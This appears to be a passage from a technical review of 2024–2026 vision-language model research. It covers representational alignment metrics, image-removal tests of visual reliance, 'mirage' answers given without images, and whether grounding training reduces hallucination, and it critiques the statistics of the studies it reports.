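Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making a network wider or deeper can also inflate its measured similarity to other networks. They correct for this by comparing each score with the scores for randomly shuffled pairs. After the correction, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but significant agreement about neighbours remained. The correction also left Herbst and colleagues' DOCCI correlation unchanged.

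*Back into Plato's Cave* argues that this remaining agreement is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, and in a collection that small, the nearest item to a car may be the only other car. With 15 million items, the overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In similar tests with a million items, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still overlapped by at least 0.35. More detailed captions raised image-text alignment, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The usual score therefore seems to track agreement about broad categories, and it may be a poor measure of whether a model can tell a red collar from a blue one.

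### Comparing separately trained models with CLIP

Herbst and colleagues also asked what counts as a high score. On MSCOCO and DOCCI, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models reached overlaps above 0.3. They beat CLIP, which scored 0.317 on MSCOCO and 0.292 on DOCCI, and SigLIP 2, which scored 0.285 and 0.258, although developers train both to match images with text. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer model built for retrieval, scored higher still, at 0.407 and 0.445, while two models of the same modality reached about 0.5.

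Even with high neighbour overlap, the separately trained models can't match pictures to captions as CLIP does unless someone trains a map between their two spaces. The result also depends on the dataset. On WIT, DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B reached at most 0.143, compared with 0.199 for CLIP and 0.079 for SigLIP 2.

### Predicting retrieval on natural and medical images

Gambetti, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Alignment*, propose a measure that treats images and texts separately, the Spectral Alignment Score (SAS). The score from images X to texts Y takes four steps:

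1. Centre the image embeddings and the text embeddings.
2. Find the principal directions of the image embeddings, with the variance λ<sub>k</sub> along each, and keep the top tenth.
3. Along each direction, compute the correlation ρ<sub>k</sub> between the images and their texts.
4. Average the sizes of the correlations, weighted by variance:

S<sub>X→Y</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>k</sub>|ρ<sub>k</sub>| / Σ<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>k</sub>

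S<sub>Y→X</sub> uses the principal directions of the texts instead, and SAS is the average of the two.

Suppose there are only two directions, both kept, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.2. If the images have variances of 4 and 1 along them, S<sub>X→Y</sub> is (4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/5 = 0.68. If the texts have variances of 1 and 4, S<sub>Y→X</sub> is 0.32. The scores differ because most of the image variance lies along the strongly correlated direction, while most of the text variance lies along the weakly correlated one.

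The SAS formula uses absolute values, so a perfect negative correlation counts as perfect alignment. Reversing the sign of every centred text embedding would leave SAS unchanged but could ruin retrieval.

Gambetti and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose dual-encoder models and two medical ones. The general models had an average SAS of 0.60 on two collections of everyday photographs, MSCOCO and Flickr30k, and 0.26 on two medical collections, ROCO and MIMIC-CXR. On medical data, S<sub>X→Y</sub> was higher than S<sub>Y→X</sub> by 0.049 on average, while on everyday photographs the two did not differ significantly. They interpret this as a sign that medical images contain more structure than the reports convey, but say they cannot establish the cause without controlled training experiments.

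SAS's rank correlation with retrieval performance was +0.97 on medical data and −0.54 on everyday photographs. For CKA, the correlations were +0.91 and −0.43. Taken at face value, the negative correlations mean that models with higher alignment scores tended to be worse at retrieval on everyday photographs.

The reversal probably comes from pooling datasets. Each correlation covers 13 models on two collections. Recall@1 was zero to three decimal places for every model on MIMIC-CXR, but averaged about 4% on ROCO. A score that is higher on ROCO for every model, but ranks the models within each collection at random, would have an average correlation of 0.75. A correlation of 0.97 would require about 0.88 within each collection. SAS may therefore be informative about individual models, although half of this evidence comes from MIMIC-CXR, where every model failed.

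Gambetti and colleagues attribute the negative result to a reversal between MSCOCO, where image-to-text recall@1 averaged 19%, and Flickr30k, where it averaged 87%. This is plausible, because if SAS was higher on MSCOCO for every model, a pooled correlation of −0.54 would be compatible with one of about +0.85 within each collection. Calculating the correlation separately for each collection would show whether this explanation is right.

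SAS cannot be compared across datasets. PubMedCLIP, a medical model, scored 0.61 on ROCO, about the same as the average general model on everyday photographs, but its top result was correct for only about 5% of images.

### When an embedding moves but the decision does not

Researchers often measure robustness by how far an image's embedding moves when the image is damaged. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) tested whether this drift predicts changes in a model's decisions. Richards applied seven kinds of damage, at five levels of severity, to 2,000 road scenes and compared CLIP's embeddings before and after.

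The decision depends on a hazard score. This is the image's highest similarity to any of six hazardous captions, such as "a cyclist in the lane", minus its highest similarity to any of five harmless ones, such as "a clear lane ahead". A positive score means the scene is hazardous.

| Damage | Rank correlation of embedding drift with change in hazard score | Decisions that flip | Hazardous to safe | Safe to hazardous |
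|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Lower resolution | 0.62 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Covering part of the image | 0.27 | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |

Drift thus predicts the effect of compression fairly well, but poorly predicts the effect of covering part of the image. Motion blur flipped the most decisions, mostly causing missed hazards, while covering part of the image mainly caused false alarms.

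The geometry explains why the two can differ. Let w be the difference between the embeddings of the closest hazardous caption and the closest harmless one. If those captions stay the closest, the hazard score changes by

w · (new image embedding − old image embedding)

Only movement along w affects the decision, so an embedding can move far at right angles to w without changing it. In theory, the change in score could have been as large as 0.7 to 1.1 times the drift, depending on the captions. Richards estimates an actual limit of 0.05 to 0.07 from the plotted results, so most of the movement was irrelevant to the decision.

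Richards had no human labels for the hazards, so a flip is a change from CLIP's own decision about the undamaged image. That decision may have been wrong, so some flips could be corrections. The flip rates also depend on the severities he chose, which included covering up to 60% of the image.

### Misalignment that may persist with scale

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that larger models will not fully align images and text, because the two contain different information. In one example, two photographs of city buildings had a similarity of 0.96, but the similarity between their captions, one about red buses and the other about a spire at night, was 0.44.

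They call two sets of representations linearly unalignable if no linear map turns each concept's vector in one set into its vector in the other. Let v<sub>i</sub> be the vectors in the first space and w<sub>i</sub> those in the second. They prove that a linear map from the first to the second exists if and only if, for all numbers a<sub>i</sub>,

Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub> = 0 implies Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub> = 0

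For example, if the vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes" in the first space, the same must be true in the second.

To test this, they collected pictures for 746 concepts and used 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models ranked the right answer among the top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%. They conclude that no linear map preserves the concepts.

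That conclusion is too strong. A relation that holds in text but not in images rules out an exact linear map from text to images. A VLM's projector maps in the other direction, and it could discard the visual details that break the analogy. Linearly independent vectors also meet the condition automatically, and 746 vectors are usually linearly independent in a space with more than 746 dimensions. A linear map fitted to such vectors might only memorise the concepts it was fitted to, so a better test is whether it works for new ones.

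Gideoni and colleagues also ran that test, combining a vision model that could classify zebras with a language model that could describe them, but removing zebras from the image-text pairs used to connect the two. The resulting VLM described one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". Across 15 held-out concepts, a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA named the concept in 21.5% of images, compared with 87.3% when trained on all the pairs. For a small captioning model tested on five concepts, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%.

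*Misalignment Between Vision-Language Representations in Vision-Language Models* offers a different explanation for the same failure, which is that text representations cluster by features such as a sentence's first word rather than by meaning.

To connect misalignment with known failures, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their image encoder. Models whose encoder had higher neighbour overlap with the language model tended to do better on four benchmarks that are hard for VLMs. The tasks include counting the legs of a three-legged chicken and matching images to captions that use similar wording but differ in meaning. On two reasoning benchmarks the correlation was close to zero, which they take as evidence that the aligned encoders were not just better overall.

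The encoders still differed in their training images and objectives. Twenty-six of the 37 were fine-tuned versions of standard encoders, many of them for narrow tasks such as detecting watermarks or reading chest X-rays. Such fine-tuning could damage both general vision and alignment, which would produce the correlation even if alignment had no effect. The reasoning benchmarks are a useful check, but they could also show no correlation if all the models did badly on them.

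Gideoni and colleagues say that most of their results do not show that misalignment caused the failures, and that they have not tested whether fixing the misalignment would reduce them. They make an exception for the held-out concepts, because they predicted that failure and then produced it. But they produced it by changing the training data. When their filter missed about 20 pairs that spelled "toothbrush" as two words, the larger model detected toothbrushes much more often. For a concept that both halves of the model already represent, a few examples may be enough to fix the failure, even if the overall alignment of images and text hardly changes.

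## Tests that remove the image

Researchers can test whether a model's answers depend on the image by asking it the same question with different images. Because the model and the wording stay fixed, this avoids the main weakness of comparisons across models.

Most studies compare a model's performance with the right image to its performance with no image, a blank image, or a shuffled image (one from another question). *To See or To Please* (2026) also uses random noise, and *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) adds images that are easy to confuse with the right one. The choice affects the result because a shuffled image contains misleading evidence, while a blank one contains none. In *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, Wang (2026) tested a three-billion-parameter model on 2,000 medical multiple-choice questions. It answered 51.7% correctly with the right images, 36.5%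 with no images, and 31.3% with shuffled ones.

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use two main measures:

visual reliance score = accuracy with the right image − accuracy with a shuffled image

image sensitivity = share of questions on which the two images lead to different answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gets five right only with the correct image, two only with the shuffled image, and one with both. Its accuracies are 60% and 30%, so its visual reliance score is 0.3. If it also switches from one wrong answer to another on one of the remaining two questions, its image sensitivity, the share of answers that change, is 8/10. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* instead describes image sensitivity as the share of answers that stay the same, so readers need to check which definition a paper uses.

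### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues found mirage rates above 60% on Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, with no images. When they asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas plate, BYR 3342. When they asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

GPT-5 counted a reply as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The count therefore includes confident replies that describe no image and excludes hedged descriptions of an imaginary one. The mirage rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence.

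Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. This is the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

A model with an accuracy of 0.55 without images and 0.70 with them has a mirage score of 0.55/0.70, or 0.79. If every question has five options, random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20. Subtracting that from both accuracies lowers the score to 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. With two options, random guessing gives 0.50, and the corrected score is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.

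Asadi and colleagues report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the amount that images added, which is equivalent to a mirage score above 0.5. On yes/no questions, such as those they took from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, a model that guesses at random without the image will have a mirage score above 0.5 unless it gets every question right with the image.

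They give enough figures to correct the scores for three benchmarks. MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) have five options, and MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) has four. Each cell shows the mirage score before and after the correction:

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.71 → 0.57 | 0.67 → 0.52 | 0.63 → 0.45 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.71 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.73 → 0.57 |
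| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.47 → 0.25 | 0.49 → 0.31 | 0.55 → 0.35 |

The average falls from 0.63 to 0.47, so images account for about half of these models' performance above guessing. Two of Gemini-3-Pro's scores are below 0.5 even before the correction, which contradicts the claim about every model and benchmark. The two analyses may have used different runs.

The most extreme result comes from ReXVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from 100,000 of its training questions and fine-tuned a text-only language model with three billion parameters on the remaining text. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. However, the model had been trained on questions from the same benchmark, which the radiologists presumably had not studied. The result is good evidence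 that many of the answers can be inferred from the text alone, but weak evidence that other models use the same clues.

Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this guessing mode with mirage mode, in which the prompt does not mention that the image is missing. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guessing mode on all three benchmarks in the table. Among MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, it scored higher in mirage mode in 23, lower in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that acts as if it had an image uses hidden patterns that it does not use when it guesses. That is possible, but they tested only one model, and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, which could have changed the answers. Whatever the explanation, designers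 who filter questions in guessing mode will miss some that models can answer without the image.

Their remedy, B-Clean, runs every model being compared in mirage mode and removes any question that at least one model gets right. With the three models in the table, this left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

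Lucky guesses probably explain much of the removal. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of questions. The filter also distorts accuracy on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, with images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. This can happen because the filter keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so a model that always gave the same answer with and without the image would score zero. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

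### Why a correct answer without the image is not proof that the model ignores it

High accuracy without images shows that a model can do well without them, but it may still use them when it has them. Someone who knows that most fire engines are red can guess the colour of one in a photograph without looking, but can also look at the photograph. Asadi and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that models never use images.

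Wang's results show the difference because they record whether the model answered each question correctly with the right image, with a shuffled image and with no image. The figures imply that the model answered about 28% of the questions correctly both with the right image and with none. On two-fifths of those, it gave a wrong answer with a shuffled image, whereas a model that ignored images would have kept its correct answer. On the other three-fifths, it was right in all three conditions, so the test provides no evidence that it used the image.

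The result also depends heavily on the questions. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions. Adding the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain.

### Removing part of the image

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) deleted visual tokens at random before they reached the language model. Deleting 75% of the tokens lowered scores on POPE, the yes/no test for invented objects, by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

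The models still need the image. Without it, six of the seven models tested scored 50% or 51% on POPE, and the seventh scored 57%. But a random quarter of the image tokens still covers the whole picture. LLaVA-1.5 keeps 144 of its 576 tokens, so an object that covers 58 patches keeps about 14 or 15. Lan and colleagues note that the image encoder may also have mixed information between patches before the tokens were deleted. POPE's questions are only about whether an object is present, so rough visual information may often be enough.

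They got more informative results by altering the object itself. They took POPE questions about objects that were present, then blacked out the object's pixels, blacked out the whole box around it, or had an image editor replace it with something else. The table gives the share of "yes" answers:

| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
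| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

Blacking out a dog's pixels leaves a silhouette that still looks like a dog, so "yes" is not an unreasonable answer. When the object is replaced instead, the right answer is always "no". There were only 117 images with replacements, but every model answered "yes" for more than a quarter of them, probably because the rest of the scene suggested the missing object, as a baseball player suggests a glove.

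Accuracy also hides changes in how strongly a model favours its answer. Lan and colleagues measured this with

Δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

For objects that were present, the mean log-odds of "yes" was 4.56 with the original image, 2.20 with the object blacked out, 1.05 with the object replaced and −0.14 with no image. A fall from 4.56 to 2.20 reduces the odds of "yes" from about 96 to 1 to about 9 to 1, but the answer is still "yes".

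### Visual reliance in medical models

Zafar and colleagues examined whether a medical model relies less on images after training that rewards only correct answers. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one on medical text and one on medical images with text. The test had 100 questions from each of four benchmarks:

| | Original | Trained on text | Trained on images and text |
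|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Visual reliance score | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Hallucinated-reasoning rate | 38% | 40% | 43% |

They conclude that training on images and text improved accuracy but weakened visual grounding. The drop in image sensitivity is the best evidence for this, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 15 points if the two models' answers are treated as independent samples. The differences in accuracy and visual reliance are not reliable, because the accuracy gain is nine questions out of 400 and each visual reliance score is uncertain by about 0.06 either way.

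The same caution applies to their most surprising result. On PathVQA, a pathology benchmark, the text-trained model answered 65% of questions correctly with shuffled images and 56% with the original ones. The 95% interval for its visual reliance score runs from −0.21 to 0.05, which includes zero, so the shuffled images may not have helped at all.

Zafar and colleagues interpret an image sensitivity of 39.8% as meaning that the other 60.2% of answers ignore the image. But an answer can also stay the same after a swap because both scans have the same correct answer. If the correct answer to 70% of a set of yes/no questions is "no", even a perfect model would change its answer after a random swap only 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

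On VQA-RAD, the visual reliance score rose from 0.09 to 0.17 after training on images and text, while image sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%. Zafar and colleagues suggest that the model had learned better shortcuts from the text, but a shortcut that ignores the image adds nothing to the visual reliance score, because it gives the same answer with either image. A simpler explanation is that the model changed its answer less often, and more of those changes came from useful evidence in the right image. With 100 questions, the rise could also be due to chance.

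The hallucinated-reasoning rate is the share of responses that make a claim about the image and give an answer that stays the same when the image is shuffled. The name is misleading because the claim may be true. For the model trained on images and text, 60.9% of answers in responses with a visual claim stayed the same, compared with 60.2% of all its answers. Knowing that the model's reasoning described the image therefore barely helps predict whether its answer depended on the image.

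Wang ran a larger test on PMC-VQA, one of the four benchmarks, with a smaller model and a short run of reinforcement learning on images and text. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, and the share of questions that the model answered correctly with the right image but not with the shuffled one fell by 0.05 points. The loss of grounding may therefore depend on how much reinforcement learning a model gets, or on its earlier training.

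### What internal probes recover

A model could have the image and still answer as if it did not, and its reply alone would not reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the model's internal vectors. They also asked each question without the image. They labelled the original response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if it pointed out that the image was missing. They then paraphrased each question four times to find pairs of wordings with the same image and meaning whose responses had different labels.

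A linear probe, a simple classifier, was trained on the internal vectors to distinguish the two kinds of response. The table compares it with a classifier that used only the text of the responses. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Ovis2.5-2B, probe | Ovis2.5-2B, text only | Qwen3-VL-32B, probe | Qwen3-VL-32B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75% | 62% | 72% | 59% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65% | 58% | 58% | 55% |
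| MedXpertQA | 68% | 67% | 57% | 45% |

The probes found a moderate signal on VQA-RAD and a weak one elsewhere. Probes trained on the difference between the vectors with and without the image did much better, at 71% to 97%. But the labels depend on how the model responds without the image, so these probes may partly detect the behaviour that defined the labels.

Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal in the image encoder or the projector. This was inevitable for the paired questions, because both questions in a pair share an image and these components process the image without the question.

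They propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text, and in the other it forms an internal representation of an image that is not there. They think the second kind is more common on VQA-RAD, where the question alone helped Ovis less in finding the right answer than it did on the other benchmarks. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it by altering the internal vectors. Their labels can also be wrong, because a model that examined the image carefully and reached the same answer as its blind guess could still get the mirage label.

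Hallucination detectors that seem to use visual evidence may rely on text instead. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced images with blank ones but kept the original captions and their labels. A detector that depends on the image should fail this test. The attention-based detector SVAR still performed well on LLaVA-1.5, so it must have used patterns in the captions, but its performance fell on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B.

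### Results on newer models

*Hearsay* (Vohra, July 2026) repeated the missing-image test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, gave the patient's age, sex and race, and asked for a diagnosis in a form that allowed the diagnosis field to be left empty. The test covered 36 combinations of patient and image type, with 100 runs of each. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations and Claude for six. Gemini did so in at most 3% of runs for any combination.

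Small changes in wording had a large effect on Claude. For a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs. When Vohra changed the phrase to "skin lesion", it gave no diagnosis in any run. In a test with a different patient, GPT-5.4 kept its most common diagnosis after the same change. A low mirage rate with one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice a missing image when the wording changes.

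Of Claude's 94 melanoma responses, 62 mentioned in the explanation that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. A judge that read only the explanation would not count these as mirages, even though software that used the diagnosis field would receive an invented diagnosis.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with the images present. Its 544 text and image questions are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Some of the drop is expected because a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent questions gets all four right only 0.97⁴ ≈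 89% of the time. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, at 92.4%.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. The 73% is a share of errors, so it also depends on how many of the questions are visual. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Even so, removing the image cannot detect errors of this kind. A model that miscounts the mugs may well give a different answer when the image is missing, so it would seem well grounded.

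## Training experiments on grounding and hallucination

Researchers can train the same model with and without extra supervision that ties words to parts of the image, then compare how often each version hallucinates. This avoids the main problem with comparing finished models. But the extra supervision can change a model in ways unrelated to grounding, as researchers found before generative VLMs became common.

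### Better accuracy from random regions

VQA-CPv2 is a set of questions about images in which the usual answers differ between training and test. For instance, most bananas might be yellow in training and green in the test. A model that answers "yellow" from the question alone would do badly on the test.

Two training methods, HINT and SCR, were designed to fix this using image regions that people had marked as important. Both measure how much the probability of an answer changes when the features of a region change slightly. HINT penalises a model if it ranks the regions differently than people do. SCR penalises it if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does.

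Both methods raised the accuracy of a model called UpDn by 8 to 9 points. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, then replaced the human marks with wrong ones. The irrelevant marks reversed the human scores, so the regions that people had ignored became the most important. The table gives accuracy on the test questions:

| Marks used in training | HINT | SCR |
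|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in every pass over the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the kinds of marks were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from regularisation, in which the extra penalty makes it harder for the model to fit the training answers. This weakens the learned link between each question and its usual answer, which helps when the usual answers change. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On VQAv2, where the usual answers stay the same, the penalty lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to about 60%.

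They confirmed that image regions were unnecessary by using a penalty that ignores them. If p is the model's scores for the possible answers, a is the correct scores and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of error, the loss is

L = BCE(p, a) + λ BCE(p, 0)

The second term pushes every score towards zero, including the correct answer's. Training with λ = 1 reached 48.9%. It is less clear how this works, because the loss is lowest when p = a/(1 + λ), which halves every score and leaves their ranking unchanged. The gain must therefore depend on how training approaches that minimum.

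Grounding was better with the human marks than with the wrong ones, but accuracy was no higher. Even with human marks, the region that most influenced the answer was among the three most relevant regions for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR.

*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) explains why accuracy on such tests is a poor measure of grounding. On two similar tests, about two-thirds of the correct answers from two models were poorly grounded. Training can therefore improve either accuracy or grounding without improving the other.

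### Training generative models to draw boxes

Developers of generative VLMs later suggested that learning to locate objects would reduce hallucination. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) tested this in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, using the language models Vicuna, Llama-3 and Phi-3. For each language model, they trained a basic version on captions and yes/no questions, and other versions with one or both of two grounding tasks added. In the referring expressions task, the model produces a bounding box from a description, or a description from a box. In the grounded captioning task, it writes a caption that includes the coordinates of each object it mentions.

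The models learned to locate objects. After training on both tasks, the Vicuna version placed 74% of its boxes correctly on the RefCOCO test, compared with 62% after training on referring expressions alone.

To measure hallucination on unfamiliar images, Geigle and colleagues used Objects365, a collection with 365 kinds of object. They had trained the models on captions from MSCOCO, which has annotations for only 80. Since CHAIR needs a list of synonyms for every kind of object, they developed CHAIR-MEN, which compares embeddings of phrases instead:

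1. Extract every noun phrase from the caption.
2. Match it to the most similar object in the image, if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.73.
3. Otherwise, match it to the most similar object that is not in the image, if the similarity exceeds 0.78. This counts as a hallucination.
4. Ignore phrases that match neither.

The order makes the measure lenient. If a photograph shows a horse, the caption says "a donkey", and the two words have a similarity of 0.75, CHAIR-MEN counts the donkey as the horse.

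They also used FaithScore, which covers colours, numbers and relations as well as objects. A language model splits the caption into simple statements, and a second VLM judges whether each one is true of the image. "A black dog on a surfboard" might become "there is a dog", "the dog is black", "there is a surfboard" and "the dog is on the surfboard". If the judge rejects one of these four statements, the score is 3/4. The judge can hallucinate too, so it may accept an invented object that is typical of the scene.

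The table compares the basic versions with those trained on both grounding tasks. Lower is better for CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, and higher is better for FaithScore:

| | CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, MSCOCO | CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, Objects365 | CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, Objects365, long captions | FaithScore, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7% → 3.6% | 12.4% → 12.6% | 26.1% → 26.1% | 88.8% → 90.2% |
| Llama-3 | 3.8% → 3.6% | 14.5% → 12.5% | 30.8% → 26.4% | 88.7% → 88.0% |
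| Phi-3 | 3.3% → 3.7% | 13.0% → 12.3% | 27.2% → 27.7% | 88.3% → 88.9% |

Only Llama-3's CHAIR<sub>i</sub> fell noticeably, and its FaithScore fell too. A Vicuna model with a different projector hallucinated slightly more after the extra training.

Geigle and colleagues found no consistent improvement on POPE either. They tested four models, including the Vicuna model with the other projector, on three sets of questions. Training on referring expressions lowered accuracy in all 12 cases when the absent objects were chosen at random, by 3.7 points on average, but raised it in all 12 when they were chosen adversarially, by an average of 3.1 points. We would expect this if the models answered "yes" less often, since they would miss more of the objects that are present but wrongly affirm fewer that are absent. The paper doesn't report the share of yes answers, which would show whether this happened.

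Asking the trained models to write grounded captions had a small effect. On Objects365, CHAIR<sub>i</sub> fell by about one percentage point on average, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects present. For the Vicuna model trained on grounded captions, the figures imply that the average caption mentioned about 0.13 fewer real objects and 0.04 fewer invented ones. On MSCOCO, CHAIR<sub>i</sub> hardly changed on average. Models still invented or misidentified objects when they drew boxes. One model drew a box around a woman who was not in the picture, and another box labelled "elephant" contained a rhinoceros.

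Geigle and colleagues trained each model on a single consumer graphics card, so they cannot rule out that grounding training helps at a larger scale.

### Positive results from 2025 and 2026

*PostAlign* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains. The team attached a separate grounding module to LLaVA-1.5. Before answering, the model produces a location token, which the module turns into an outline and a box. If the object is absent, the model should produce a rejection token instead.

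They tested the parts of this system on HaloQuest, a benchmark of misleading and difficult questions. One false-premise question asks for the breed of a dog when the image contains no dog. Human judges accepted these shares of the answers:

| | False premise | Visually challenging | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grounding module | 2.0% | 23.5% | 2.5% |
| Outlines and boxes | 9.9% | 33.9% | 9.9% |
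| Outlines, boxes and rejection | 33.2% | 38.3% | 31.4% |

About three-quarters of the gain on false premises and insufficient context came with the rejection token. On visually challenging questions, 70% of the gain came with the outlines and boxes. Wu and colleagues did not test rejection without the grounding module, so it is unclear whether rejection needs the module or whether training on questions about absent objects would be enough.

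On POPE, the full system raised the seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 80.5% to 84.4%. Training the model to write boxes as text, much as Geigle and colleagues had done, raised it only to 82.5%. The study did measure localisation, and the full system placed 88.2% of boxes correctly on RefCOCO. Average attention was also more concentrated with grounding, but the study did not test whether this predicts which answers improved.

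*Towards Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Refining Textual Embeddings* (Agrawal, KV et al., 2025) introduces VisAlign, a method that adds visual information to the embedding of every word in the prompt. VisAlign averages the visual tokens into one vector, appends it to each word's embedding, and uses a trained matrix to shrink the result to the embedding's original size. Video-LLaVA trained with VisAlign scored 23.3% on MMVP, a test of fine visual differences, compared with 14.0% when trained without it.

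They also report higher accuracy for three models on an adversarial version of POPE. The published precision and recall imply how often each model affirmed an absent object:

| | Accuracy | Present objects affirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 54.1% → 57.1% | 99.6% → 98.3% | 91% → 84% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69% → 71% | 97.7% → 97.1% | 59% → 55% |
| Open-Qwen2VL | 53.1% → 55.7% | 8.3% → 47.6% | 2% → 36% |

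Open-Qwen2VL originally answered "no" to almost everything. VisAlign raised its accuracy and F1, but also made it answer "yes" for far more objects that were absent. Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as a reduction in hallucination for all three models. Their only evidence on grounding is a set of attention heatmaps from the first six layers of Video-LLaVA, and they give no measure of how much the attention changed. They also found slight losses on questions about celebrities and landmarks, which depend more on knowledge.

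Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, leave the weights unchanged and adjust the model's internal vectors as it generates text. If a token's vector changes sharply between layers, their method adds back a fifth of the earlier layer's vector. If the vector for the current word differs sharply from the one for the previous word, the method moves it 30% of the way back toward the previous one. Both kinds of change were larger for hallucinated objects than for real ones. Despite the method's name, neither measures how closely images and text correspond, so the results are not evidence about representational alignment.

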